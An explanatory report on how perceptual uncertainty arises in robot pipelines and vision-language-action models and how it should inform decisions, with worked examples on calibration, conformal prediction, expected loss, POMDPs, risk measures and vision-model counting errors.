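# Perceptual uncertainty in robots and how it should reach their decisions

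## What is perceptual uncertainty in a robot?

Perceptual uncertainty is the doubt about the state of the world that remains after a robot's sensors have taken their readings. A camera, for example, produces grids of colour values, from which software has to infer how many objects are present, how far away they are and what they are made of. These inferences can be wrong. Roboticists have worked on this problem for decades, often by having the robot keep a belief, which in this field means a probability distribution over the possible states of the world. The subject has changed because robots now also run on vision-language-action models (VLAs), neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction directly into movements and need not represent a belief at any stage.

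A robot clearing a table after dinner must first judge how many glasses there are, how far the nearest one is from the edge, and whether that one is glass or plastic. Two tumblers in line with the camera look like one. A clear rim is hard to see against a pale tablecloth, which leaves the robot little to measure distance from. A plastic wine glass looks much like a real one in a picture but behaves quite differently under a firm grip. Robots already do this kind of work. In *π_0*, Black, Brown and colleagues (2024) had their VLA clear a table, which required sorting unfamiliar objects into dishes and trash.

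*The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Jeong, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes the situation as a chain. The physical state x produces an observation o = h(x), the network turns o into an internal representation, and the representation produces an action. The network never has access to x itself. If a table with three glasses and a table with four produce the same picture, no network, however large, can tell them apart from that picture. A sensible belief would then be something like a 70% chance of three glasses and a 30% chance of four. It is an open question whether anything like those two probabilities exists inside a VLA, and whether the arm would move differently if they changed.

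### From pixels to motors

The older design is modular. A detector draws boxes around likely glasses and gives each box a label and a score. A tracker links boxes across frames, so that it counts a glass only once if the glass disappears behind the jug and reappears. A prediction module estimates where moving things, which on a dinner table are mostly hands, will go next. A planner picks the robot's movement, and a controller turns it into motor commands. *System-Level Analysis of Module Uncertainty Quantification in the Autonomy Pipeline* (2024) treats such a pipeline as a series of functions, each with a nominal output and an optional measure of uncertainty. A module that doesn't measure uncertainty passes on a null value in its place.

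The design can therefore represent uncertainty, and a planner can use it. *The Role of Predictive Uncertainty and Diversity in Embodied AI* (2024) draws samples from the detector's distribution and plans for each one. With ten samples, seven showing three glasses and three showing four, the planner produces ten movements. If all ten movements are the same, the uncertainty about the count does not yet affect what the robot does.

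Designers often don't pass perceptual uncertainty on to the rest of the system. *Propagating State Uncertainty Through Trajectory Forecasting* (Ivanovic, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes this problem in self-driving cars, where perception typically passed only the most likely state of each object to prediction, even though many trackers already computed the uncertainty around it. The resulting predictions were overconfident. Adding this uncertainty as an input did not fix the problem, because the training objective most rewarded forecasts concentrated tightly around the one future that happened. The forecasts stayed too narrow until the team added a term that penalised overconfidence.

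Some modular systems are more careful. In a demonstration in *TAMPAgent* (2026), a toy penguin hides most of an apple from every viewpoint the robot can reach. The system records the apple's location as a hypothesis in words, and its planner rejects any grasp of the apple until a colour-and-depth camera has measured the apple's position. In the meantime, the system can plan to move the penguin because it has already measured the penguin's position.

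A VLA replaces the modules with one network, which usually starts as a vision-language model (VLM), a model that takes images and text and answers in text. *OpenVLA* (2024) describes an open example with seven billion parameters. Two image encoders turn a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into a list of vectors, one for each small patch. A projector converts the vectors into the input format of a language model, which reads them together with the instruction and outputs a movement in seven dimensions. If the picture spans a table 1.5 metres wide, one pixel covers almost 7 millimetres, which is coarse for a glass near the edge. VLAs usually have no tracker either. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026), a survey of 89 works, found that most VLAs take in only the current time step, so when the jug hides a glass, the input no longer includes that glass.

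VLAs differ in how they produce movement, and the difference matters a lot for studying uncertainty. OpenVLA outputs discrete action tokens. Its designers divided the range of each action dimension into 256 equal bins and replaced the 256 least used entries in the language model's vocabulary with these bins. The model then predicts a movement as it would predict a word, with a probability for every bin. *Hermite Curves as Trajectory Priors for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) gives the probability of the whole movement as the product of the token probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it. If each of seven tokens has a probability of 0.9, the movement has a probability of 0.48.

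The alternative is flow matching, which Kadam and Parsa call the current default in frontier systems. Here the action head, the part of the VLA that produces the movement, starts from random noise and pushes it towards a plausible movement in small steps. During training the network sees a demonstrated movement A mixed with noise ε, and learns to predict the velocity A − ε, the direction and distance from the noise to the demonstration. In use it has only noise and the current observation o, and it repeats the update

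A ← A + δ · v(A, o)

where v is the learned velocity and δ the step size. Black and colleagues use ten steps of 0.1. In a toy case with a single number, noise of 1.4 and a correct movement of −0.6 give a velocity of −2.0, so each step subtracts 0.2 and the tenth lands on −0.6. The real output in their model is an action chunk, a short sequence of future movements (50 of them) that the policy produces at once. "Policy" is the general word for the rule, usually a trained network, that turns observations into actions. The same recipe works at much greater size: *ScaleVLA* (2026), a model with 552 billion parameters, generates its chunks in four steps.

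A chunk made this way comes without a probability. Different noise leads to different movements, so the network does define a distribution over movements, but calculating the probability of one particular movement is hard because it requires tracking how the flow stretches and squeezes the space of movements. *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Flow-Matching Policies for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) says this takes a lot of computation or is intractable for online control. *π_RL* (2025) adds that the exact calculation becomes inaccurate with few denoising steps, which is how robots run these models. Standard reinforcement learning depends on this probability, so both papers had to work around its absence. In November 2026, *Two-Stage Post-Training for Flow-Based Embodied Foundation Models* (2026) still listed the missing likelihoods as a central challenge.

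One can instead run the action head several times with fresh noise and look at the spread of its outputs. *LM-X* (2026) points out that this spread does not distinguish between having several good ways to do a task and control that has become unpredictable. A robot that can pass the jug on either side will show a wide spread even if it is certain about everything on the table. In principle, the samples can also agree when perception is wrong, for example if they all move toward a reflection. Some VLAs use regression heads, described in the review *Physical AI* (2026), which output one movement and no distribution.

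### Where doubt drops out

The detection threshold is the crudest place where uncertainty is discarded. Suppose the detector gives the half-hidden tumbler a score of 0.35 and the designer has set the cut-off at 0.5. The detector drops the tumbler, and the planner receives a table with one glass missing and no record of the uncertain detection. A low score is a poor reason to discard an obstacle. *Safe Multi-Robot Coordination via VLM-LLM Reasoning and Reachability Analysis* (2026) kept the 89 of its 973 detections that had no usable confidence and treated them as maximally uncertain, because deleting them would have removed real obstacles. Detection confidence accounted for about 9% of the variation in the multi-robot system's risk score, compared with 37% for distance to the nearest obstacle.

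A classifier may pass on only its most probable label. If it assigns 55% to plastic and 45% to glass, it outputs "plastic", just as it would at 99%, and the gripper closes with the force that suits plastic.

Averaging is harder to spot. If a network averages the vectors from many image patches, strong evidence for a glass in one patch can give the same mean as weak evidence spread over several. Kadam and Parsa describe a family of dual-system VLAs in which a slow VLM passes information to a fast action module as latent features, which are internal vectors with no fixed meaning. The action module cannot recover anything those features leave out. Some robots also average overlapping action chunks to reduce jitter, which *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) calls temporal ensembling. If an older chunk passes the glass on the left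 and a newer one passes it on the right, averaging them discards their informative disagreement and produces a path through the glass.

Finally, the robot executes the most likely action without using the uncertainty that is still present in the network's output. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, describe this as the normal procedure for token-based VLAs. The model may put 34% on one action bin and 33% on another, and the arm moves just as it would at 99%.

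### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

Perceptual uncertainty can be epistemic or aleatoric. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, and more data or another look could reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness or noise that more training data would not remove. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, compare a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili would give even odds in both cases, but could look up the word in a dictionary, while the result of the toss can't be known in advance. A robot that has never encountered a plastic wine glass has epistemic uncertainty about its material. If sensor noise shifts the measured distance to the edge by a few millimetres from frame to frame, that uncertainty is aleatoric.

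A tumbler hidden behind another tumbler fits awkwardly into the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, because more training pictures won't reveal it but moving the camera to the left will. Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that two classes that overlap on one feature may separate cleanly once the learner has a second, so whether a doubt is reducible depends on the set-up, which a robot can change by moving its camera. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) adds a class for doubt that is epistemic but removable only by changing where the data come from, which seems to fit the hidden tumbler. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) would drop the two-way split and derive uncertainty from a decision and its loss, which is close to how decision theory already treats a robot's choices. This report keeps the two terms because they separate doubt that justifies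 a second look from doubt the robot can only allow for.

A single probability does not show which kind of uncertainty the robot has. A classifier could output "plastic, 50%" because it was trained on thousands of such glasses, half of them plastic, or because it was trained on nothing like this glass.

The terms shift slightly for robot policies, because a policy learns movements. Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, treat epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty about which actions the training demonstrations imply in a given situation. Aleatoric uncertainty then includes the case where demonstrators solved the task in several valid ways. They note that flow-based VLAs give no epistemic estimate by themselves, and that an unfamiliar scene need not lead to failure, since a robot may clear a purple glass without trouble even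 if it has never seen one.

### Judging a confidence score

Suppose the robot attaches a confidence to each attempt at picking up a glass. Calibration measures how closely that confidence matches the observed success rate. If the robot is well calibrated, 80% of its attempts at 80% confidence should succeed. Failure discrimination measures how reliably failed attempts get lower confidence than successful ones.

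For example, a robot makes ten attempts at a task. Its confidence is 0.9 on five attempts, of which four succeed, and 0.6 on the other five, of which two succeed. Expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and success rate in each group, weighted by group size. The gaps here are 0.1 and 0.2, so the error is 0.15. With real data, few attempts share the same confidence, so Zollo and Zemel sort the attempts by confidence and divide the list into equal bins. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. Here it is 0.225, and lower is better.

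The usual measure of failure discrimination is AUROC, the fraction of success-failure pairs in which the success had the higher confidence, with ties counted as half. Here the count is 17 out of 24 pairs, or 0.71. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Two other scores for the same ten attempts show how far these measures can part:

| Stated confidence | Expected calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
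|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or 0.6, as above | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.71 |
| 0.6 on every attempt | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 on each success, 0.90 on each failure | 0.37 | 0.32 | 1 |

The constant score is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which glass to leave alone. The score in the bottom row separates every failure from the successes, but anyone who took its 90% at face value would break four glasses. A correction learned from past attempts could map that 0.90 to something near zero, but it couldn't make the constant score distinguish one glass from another. The constant score has a worse Brier score than the slightly miscalibrated score in the top row, because the Brier score also rewards confidence that moves away from the average in the right direction.

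The kind of uncertainty estimate a robot needs depends on its use. Keller and colleagues observe that a ranking may be enough for handing the most doubtful cases to a supervisor. But the robot needs an actual probability to weigh a risk of breakage against the drawbacks of waiting.

It also has to be clear what the confidence is about. A probability on an action token concerns the next movement. Zollo and Zemel use it as a stand-in for the chance that the whole attempt succeeds, and say that the link needs testing. Neither is the probability that there are three glasses on the table. If the arm starts with the same move whether there are three or four, the token can have a probability of 0.99 even when the count is a guess.

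### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses past errors to set a threshold so that the true answer is covered at a chosen rate. Suppose a robot has estimated the distance from a glass to the table edge 99 times, and someone has measured the true distance each time with a ruler, giving 99 errors. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) gives the rule for choosing the threshold: add one to the number of errors, multiply by the target rate, round up, and take the error at that rank, counting from the smallest. For a 90% target, 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest error. If that error is 1.6 centimetres and the robot estimates that the next glass is 4 centimetres from the edge, the interval runs from 2.4 to 5.6 centimetres. This works because a new error, if it comes from the same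 source as the old ones, is equally likely to fall at any of 100 ranks, and 90 of those ranks are at or below the threshold.

The rule assumes nothing about the network, and it holds even when the score is bad. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of a score made of random noise. The resulting sets still cover the truth at the guaranteed rate, but they are too large and arbitrary to be useful. The guaranteed rate is also an average over cases. If nine glasses in ten are tumblers and the intervals cover 97% of those, they can cover as few as 27% of the wine glasses and still reach 90% overall. The guarantee also requires new cases to resemble the old ones, so a robot whose 99 errors come from a laboratory with ceiling lights has no guarantee at a candlelit table.

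## How should uncertainty change what a robot does?

A robot that sees a 10% chance that an object is glass should choose its grip based on both that probability and how bad each possible mistake would be. Decision theory calls the badness of an outcome its loss. An action's expected loss is the average of its possible losses, weighted by their probabilities, and the usual rule is to pick the action with the lowest expected loss.

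Say the robot can close its gripper fast or slowly. A fast grip breaks glass, at a cost of 20, and does plastic no harm. A slow grip is safe for both materials but costs 1 in lost time. If p is the probability that the object is glass, the expected costs are

fast grip: 20 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = 20p

slow grip: 1 × p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1

The fast grip is right only when 20p is less than 1, which means p is below 5%. A robot that is 90% sure of plastic has p = 0.1, so the fast grip has an expected loss of 2 and the slow grip has a loss of 1. It should use the slow grip even though the object is probably plastic. Across a hundred such objects, fast grips would break about ten glasses, for a total loss of 200, compared with 100 for slow grips.

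In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) derives the threshold for any two-way choice of this kind. It equals a / (a + b), where a is the extra loss from being cautious when there was no danger and b is the extra loss from being bold when there was. Here a = 1 − 0 and b = 20 − 1, which gives 1/20 again. A classifier that passes on only the label "plastic" has in effect used a threshold of 50%, when the right threshold is 5%.

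Elkan also warns against assigning a cost of 0 to a decision just because it was correct. Gripping real glass slowly is correct, but it should still have a cost, because the robot loses the same second whether or not the object is glass. The error hardly matters when a breakage has a cost of 20, but if that cost were 2, the error would move the threshold for gripping slowly from 1/2 to 1/3.

### What a second look is worth

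The robot could also look again before gripping. The value of information is how much better the robot can expect to do by learning something before it acts, and it can calculate this from the same numbers.

With a 10% chance of glass, the best the robot can do without looking is the slow grip, at a cost of 1. Now suppose a second look costs 0.2 and always identifies the material. Nine times in ten it reveals plastic, and the robot uses the fast grip at no further cost. One time in ten it reveals glass, and the robot pays 1 for the slow grip. The total is

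0.2 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.3

The information is worth 0.9 before its price and 0.7 after it.

Real looks are fallible. If the look is right 90% of the time for both materials, there are four possible cases:

| Material | Result of the look | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Glass | "glass" | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 |
| Glass | "plastic" | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 |
| Plastic | "plastic" | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 |
| Plastic | "glass" | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 |

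The result is "plastic" with probability 0.01 + 0.81 = 0.82. The chance of glass is then 0.01 / 0.82, or 1.2%, which is under the 5% threshold, so the robot grips fast at an expected cost of 20 × 0.0122 = 0.244. The result is "glass" with probability 0.18. The chance of glass is then 0.09 / 0.18 = 50%, and the robot grips slowly at a cost of 1. Altogether:

0.2 + 0.82 × 0.244 + 0.18 × 1 ≈ 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.18 = 0.58

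That is still well below 1. The same calculation for other accuracies shows that the look has to be right more than 75% of the time to be worth taking. At accuracies between 50% and about 68%, the look has no benefit at all, because the robot would grip slowly whatever the result.

The look is worth most when the two grips are equally good, which happens at a 5% chance of glass. Perfect information saves 0.95 there, compared with 0.5 at a 50% chance, where the robot is least sure of the material. A robot that looked again whenever its classifier was near 50/50 would often be spending its time on objects where looking helps less.

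This calculation assumes that a second look won't repeat the first one's mistake, but it may well do so from the same angle in the same light. The same calculation applies to asking a person, where the drawback is the interruption.

### Planning with beliefs

A robot clearing a table makes many such choices in a row, and each one affects what it can see and do next. The standard framework for this is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, set out for AI researchers, drawing on earlier work in operations research. A POMDP has

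- a set of states s, such as "glass" and "plastic"
- a set of actions a, such as the fast grip, the slow grip and the look
- a transition function T(s, a, s′), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′
- a set of observations o, and an observation function O(s′, a, o), the probability of observing o after action a has led to s′
- a reward R(s, a), which here would be the costs with a minus sign

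After each action and observation the robot updates its belief b, which gives state s the probability b(s):

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

where the sum runs over all the old states s. The sum carries the old belief through the effects of the action. The factor O then gives more weight to states in which the observation was likely, and the division makes the probabilities add up to 1. The table of four cases was an example: looking doesn't change the material, so a "plastic" result turns a 10% chance of glass into 0.1 × 0.1 / 0.82, or 1.2%.

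A policy in this framework maps beliefs to actions. Kurniawati (2021), in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes (POMDPs) and Robotics*, gives the equation that the best one satisfies:

V(b) = max over a of [ R(b, a) + γ Σ Pr(o | a, b) V(b′) ]

V(b) is the value of holding belief b, R(b, a) is the expected immediate reward for taking action a, and γ is a number below 1 that discounts later rewards. The equation contains no bonus for gathering information. Looking has a low immediate reward, but it can still be the best action because the second term includes the value of the beliefs it leads to, from which the robot can act better. Kaelbling and colleagues consider it a strength that the framework has no separate class of information-gathering actions, because nearly everything a robot does both changes the world and reveals something about it.

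The tiger problem shows what an optimal policy looks like. An agent faces two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a prize behind the other. Opening the prize door gives a reward of 10, and opening the tiger's door gives a penalty of 100. The agent can also listen, which carries a penalty of 1 and indicates the correct side 85% of the time. After a door opens, the game resets with the tiger behind a random door.

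If an agent has only one turn and gives probability b to the tiger being on the left, the expected value of opening the right-hand door is 10b − 100(1 − b). This is greater than the −1 for listening only when 110b > 99, which means b must be above 90%. At 50%, the expected value of opening the door is −45.

With more turns the agent can build up evidence. One growl from the left raises b from 50% to 85%, where opening the right-hand door is still worth −6.5. A second growl from the left raises it to

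0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²) = 97%

and the door is now worth about 6.7. A growl from the other side would have cancelled the first and returned the agent to 50%. The optimal long-run policy is to keep listening until one side leads by two growls. Reaching that lead takes 2.7 turns of listening on average, so the agent earns about 4 per door.

The agent does better to stop at a lead of two, which earns 1.08 per turn, compared with 0.98 for a lead of three. A lead of three would earn more per door, about 5.2, but it takes longer to reach, and the agent has more doors to open. The right amount of looking therefore depends on what else the robot could be doing. It also depends on how accurate the sensor is. When Kaelbling and colleagues lowered the accuracy of listening to 65%, the optimal policy required a lead of five, since a lead of two would leave the agent only 78% sure.

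### Why robots don't solve the problem exactly

The tiger problem has two states, but ten objects on a table, each either glass or plastic and in one of ten places, give 20¹⁰ combinations, or about ten trillion. With n states, a belief is a point in a space of n − 1 dimensions, and the planner has to find a good action for every region of that space. Kurniawati calls this the curse of dimensionality. The curse of history arises because plans branch at every possible observation as the planner looks further ahead. Even the tiger problem, with three actions and two sounds, has 3¹⁵ different four-step plans, about 14 million, though good algorithms discard most of them early.

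Finding the optimal policy is PSPACE-hard, and nobody knows an efficient general method for such problems. In 1998 Kaelbling and colleagues found their exact algorithm impractical beyond about 15 states and 15 observations. Progress since then has come from approximation. Kurniawati describes a solver that handled 870 states in about 50 hours by planning only for a sample of the beliefs the robot could reach. *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics* (2022), a survey, reports that planners which sample possible futures while the robot runs are now a favoured choice. It still lists continuous states and actions, high-dimensional sensor data and the need for accurate models among the main difficulties, and a camera above a dinner table involves all of them. The observation function alone would have to give the probability of every possible picture for every arrangement of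 glasses.

A robot can also learn an approximate policy by reinforcement learning. In *Simulating Human Audiovisual Search Behavior*, Cho, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained an agent this way to search for the source of a sound in virtual reality, with a small penalty for turning its head and a larger one for walking. Like the human participants, the trained agent turned its head first and walked only if the location was still ambiguous.

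The simplest shortcut is to assume that the most likely state is the true one and plan from there. Platt, Tedrake and colleagues argue in *Belief space planning assuming maximum likelihood observations* that such a planner never acts to reduce its uncertainty, because it assumes it has none. In the glass example, this planner grips fast, with an expected loss of 2, compared with 0.58 for the robot that takes the 90% reliable look.

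### Blind, sceptical and verifying agents

Designers can also use a simple rule with a confidence threshold. Szczecina (2026), in *Risk-Aware Decision Policies for Agents Under Noisy Perception*, compared three such rules in a simulated world where agents look for food among stationary predators. The study used no robots or cameras, but as with the glass, one mistake is much worse than the other. Touching a predator kills the agent, while avoiding food only means missing a meal.

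Each run had 50 agents, 150 food items and 20 predators, and lasted at most 750 steps. An agent received a label, "food" or "predator", that was wrong with probability ε, along with a second noisy signal, and used Bayes' rule to combine them into a probability. Blind agents acted on whichever class was more probable. Sceptical agents acted only when one class had a probability above 65%. When neither class passed that threshold, verifying agents stood still to get a more accurate observation, which used energy and time.

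With ε at 0.1 or below, blind, sceptical and verifying agents did about equally well, surviving around 700 steps on average over 20 random seeds. Blind agents still survived about 650 steps at ε = 0.2 but only 200 at ε = 0.5. Survival fell more gradually for the sceptical and verifying agents, and the verifying agents lived longest throughout. Szczecina then made agents 1.5 times as likely to mistake a predator for food. Under the heaviest noise, the sceptical agents now did little better than the blind ones, while the verifying agents still did well and also ate more.

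As noise increased, starvation accounted for a larger share of the verifying agents' deaths. This was partly because verification used energy, and partly because agents could die in only two ways and these agents rarely died the other way. Szczecina doesn't report how much energy each observation used, so the results don't show how much it could use before verification stopped being worthwhile.

The 65% threshold is also hard to defend because it is the same for approaching as for avoiding, although wrongly approaching is fatal and wrongly avoiding only means missing a meal. An agent with a 95% threshold for approaching might have done better than any of the three. The study is therefore good evidence against ignoring doubt, but weaker evidence about how much caution is right.

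### When the best estimate is enough

There is an important class of problems in which a robot can ignore its uncertainty and lose nothing. Control theorists call this certainty equivalence: the optimal controller treats its best estimate as if it were the truth. It holds for linear-quadratic-Gaussian problems, which *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2019) writes as

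x′ = Ax + Bu + w and y = Cx + v

Here x is the state, x′ the next state, u the command, y the measurement, and w and v Gaussian noise. The cost is quadratic in the error and the command. The best command is then u = K x̂, where x̂ is the estimated state and K is a fixed matrix that depends on the dynamics and the costs. The noise level affects x̂ but not K.

A single movement shows why. Suppose the hand should go to position x, and the robot's belief about x has mean m and variance σ². If the hand goes to a, the expected squared error is

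E[(a − x)²] = (a − m)² + σ²

The robot can only influence the first part, which is smallest at a = m. The expected loss there is 1 with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre and 9 with a standard deviation of 3 centimetres, but the hand should go to the same place in both cases.

*Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem* (Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson, 2026) describes certainty equivalence as the simplest and most widely used policy for control with incomplete observations. The paper adds that the policy is generally suboptimal outside the linear-quadratic-Gaussian case because it ignores the value of information. In the linear-quadratic-Gaussian case, a robot's movements change the state but not how precisely the robot can know it, so the robot gains nothing by moving for a better view.

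A camera on a robot's wrist breaks this condition, because it measures better from some positions than from others. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (Corva, 2026) gives a small example in which everything is linear and Gaussian except that the noise variance is 1 + x², so the sensor gets worse away from zero. Before the measurement, the agent's variance is 2 wherever it goes. The measurement reduces the variance to 0.67 if the agent stays at zero, but only to 1.43 if it moves to x = 2. The agent's position therefore affects how much it learns. A certainty-equivalent controller, which uses only the best estimate, ignores this, and the loss can be serious. *Learning and Control Beyond Linearity* (2026) studies systems in which the command affects the measurement, and finds cases where the certainty-equivalent controller is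 optimal, cases where it is suboptimal, and cases where it is at a local maximum of the objective to be minimized.

Certainty equivalence fails when errors in one direction are worse than errors in the other, even if the sensor stays the same. Suppose a gripper moves fast towards a glass and has to slow down before it makes contact. The penalty is 1 for each centimetre too early, for lost time, and 19 for each centimetre too late, for damage. Moving the slowdown point slightly further forward saves time if the glass is beyond it and does damage if the glass is nearer. These effects balance where the chance that the glass is nearer is 1 / (1 + 19), or 5%, so the gripper should slow down there. *Quantiles as optimal point forecasts* (Gneiting, 2011) gives the general result that the best forecast is the mean under a quadratic loss and a quantile under a lopsided linear loss. The quantile's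 level depends on the ratio of the two penalties.

For a normal distribution, the 5% quantile lies 1.645 standard deviations below the mean. If the estimated distance is 40 centimetres with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre, the gripper should slow down at 38.4 centimetres. If the standard deviation is 2 centimetres, it should slow down at 36.7 centimetres, even though the estimated distance is the same.

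People make this kind of adjustment when they reach. In *Risky visuomotor choices during rapid reaching in childhood*, adults touched a target next to a penalty zone and aimed further from the zone when the penalty was larger or the zone was closer. A regression of their aim points on those that would have maximised their winnings, given each person's precision, had a slope of 0.97.

Irreversible contact causes a different problem, because a controller that acts on its best estimate relies on correcting errors at the next step, and it can't repair a crushed glass. Contact is also nonlinear, since the force on the fingers is zero until they touch the object and can then rise sharply. Platt and colleagues make a similar point about planners that assume one outcome and replan if it doesn't occur. These planners work very well when no outcome is terrible, but they can't hedge against an unlikely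 disaster.

### Three standards for acceptable risk

Minimising expected cost is one standard among several. A chance constraint caps the probability of harm, and the robot chooses the lowest-cost action within that cap. Under worst-case protection, the robot chooses the action whose worst possible outcome is least bad. The table applies all three standards to the two grips, with a 1% cap on the chance of breakage. The last row is for an heirloom that would cost 2,000 to break.

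| Object and chance that it is glass | Least expected cost | 1% cap on breakage | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 10% | slow | slow | slow |
| Ordinary, 3% | fast | slow | slow |
| Ordinary, 0.1% | fast | fast | slow |
| Heirloom, 0.1% | slow | fast | slow |

Expected cost is the only one of the three that weighs the severity and likelihood of harm against the drawbacks of caution. If the costs are right, it also gives the lowest total cost over many decisions. *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (Majumdar and Pavone, 2017) objects that an average can hide a rare disaster, so a car's average safety would reassure few passengers. A designer can raise the cost of a crash until the behaviour looks sensible, but Majumdar and Pavone warn that this easily turns into tinkering with the cost function. Someone also has to decide how much cost to assign to injuries.

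A chance constraint doesn't require assigning a value to each harm, and a limit such as "at most one collision in a thousand trips" is easy to state and check. Majumdar and Pavone consider it suitable for yes-or-no events like collisions. Its weakness is that harm beyond the limit can grow without affecting the decision, as in the heirloom row. In their example, two controllers each have three possible outcomes, with probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%. The first controller's losses are 1, 2 and 3. The second's are 1, 1.99 and ten billion. A criterion based only on the lowest loss level that is exceeded at most 30% of the time favors the second, because 1.99 is less than 2. Even if the risk of each action is capped, the total risk can become large. If each grip has a 0.1% chance of breakage, a thousand independent grips have a 63% chance of at least one breakage.

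Worst-case protection needs no probabilities, which is attractive when nobody trusts them. Majumdar and Pavone accept it for low-level tasks such as following a planned path. As a general standard it is too restrictive, since a car that had to rule out every possible crash could never drive. In the table, the robot grips slowly whenever the object could be glass, so better perception doesn't help unless it rules out glass completely.

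Majumdar and Pavone show that adding a penalty for uncertainty, such as the variance of the cost, to the expected cost can make a robot choose the worse of two controllers. For example, under four equally likely disturbances, one controller might have costs of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and another 2, 2, 3 and 4. The first never has a higher cost than the second, but its costs are more spread out. Its mean plus variance is therefore 3.75, compared with 3.44 for the second, so a robot minimizing that sum picks the second.

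Majumdar and Pavone favour a family of measures that includes conditional value at risk, the average cost over a chosen worst fraction of outcomes. Suppose a fast grip has a small chance p of breaking a glass, at a cost of 20. If the robot averages over the worst fifth of outcomes, the grip costs 20p / 0.2 = 100p, and the highest acceptable chance of breakage falls from 5% to 1%. Averaging over all outcomes gives the expected cost, and shrinking the fraction towards zero approaches the worst case. Conditional value at risk seems the most sensible compromise for a robot that handles breakable things, although somebody still has to choose the fraction. It can also be inconsistent over time. Majumdar and Pavone give an example of a plan that counts as unacceptable at the start but acceptable in every situation that could follow.

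All of these standards except the worst case need a trustworthy probability, and the more serious the harm, the smaller the probabilities that matter. If a mistake is 100,000 times as bad as the delay that would prevent it, the expected-cost threshold is a 1 in 100,000 chance of a mistake. A tester would need about 300,000 cases in which the robot reported "certainly plastic", none of them glass, to show with 95% confidence that the report is wrong no more often than that.

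## Do vision models know when their counts, distances and identifications are wrong?

VLMs are the easiest place to check whether a robot's probabilities deserve trust, because researchers can ask them how many glasses there are, how far apart two of them stand or whether a certain cup is on the table, and compare the answers with the truth. Most VLAs start from a VLM, so they may inherit its weaknesses. The results depend heavily on the model tested. Frontier models of late 2026 are much better at listing what is in a picture than the small open models whose internals researchers can examine, and nearly all the evidence about internal confidence comes from the small ones.

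### Counts

In 2025, VLMs still had trouble counting small numbers of plain shapes. In *Your Vision-Language Model Can't Even Count to 20*, Guo, Huang and colleagues (2025) drew triangles, squares and circles on a white background without overlaps, with 1 to 20 of each type present. GPT-4o gave the exact count 44% of the time with one type of shape, 39% with two and 23% with three. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 58%, 54% and 30%. The errors were mostly small, averaging 7% of the true count for GPT-4o with one type and 17% with three. Guo and colleagues call counting a single type reliable, which seems generous. They attribute the decline to mixing types, but pictures with more types also had more shapes, so crowding may explain part of it.

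Newer models can do far better, but the totals they state don't always reflect this. In October 2026, Shi, Gan and Jiang tested three commercial models on 50 synthetic scenes, each with 121 to 200 small shapes of five types (*From Seeing to Reporting*, 2026). The prompt asked for a list of every shape's type and position, followed by totals for each type. In one scene with 173 shapes, GPT-6.1 listed exactly 173, each within 20 pixels of a different shape of the right type, but the totals in the same response added up to 188.

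This was typical. GPT-6.1 wrote a perfect list in 20 of the 50 scenes, but its stated totals were wrong in 19 of those. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote a perfect list in 39 scenes, counting "diamond" as correct for a rotated square, and its totals were wrong in all 39. The table compares the two counts within the same responses. The error is the difference from the true number, summed over the five types and averaged over scenes. Each model ran at its lowest reasoning setting.

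| Model | Error of stated totals | Error when code counts the list |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 | 10.1 | 1.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 18.5 | 5.4 (0.4 if "diamond" counts as "square") |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 46.6 | 95.0 |

A few lines of code therefore remove most of the error for GPT-6.1 and Sonnet 5.5. The usual practice is to ask for totals first and believe them. Asking for the list first, correcting the names and then counting by code reduced the error by 85.2% for GPT-6.1 and 98.8% for Sonnet 5.5 relative to that practice, for about the price of one call.

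It worsened the results for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Most entries in the model's lists had no valid type, some positions repeated, and an automatic check flagged 45 of the 50 lists. The default reasoning setting reduced the flagged share from 90% to 12%. Even with that setting and twice the output limit, none of the 50 counts was exact.

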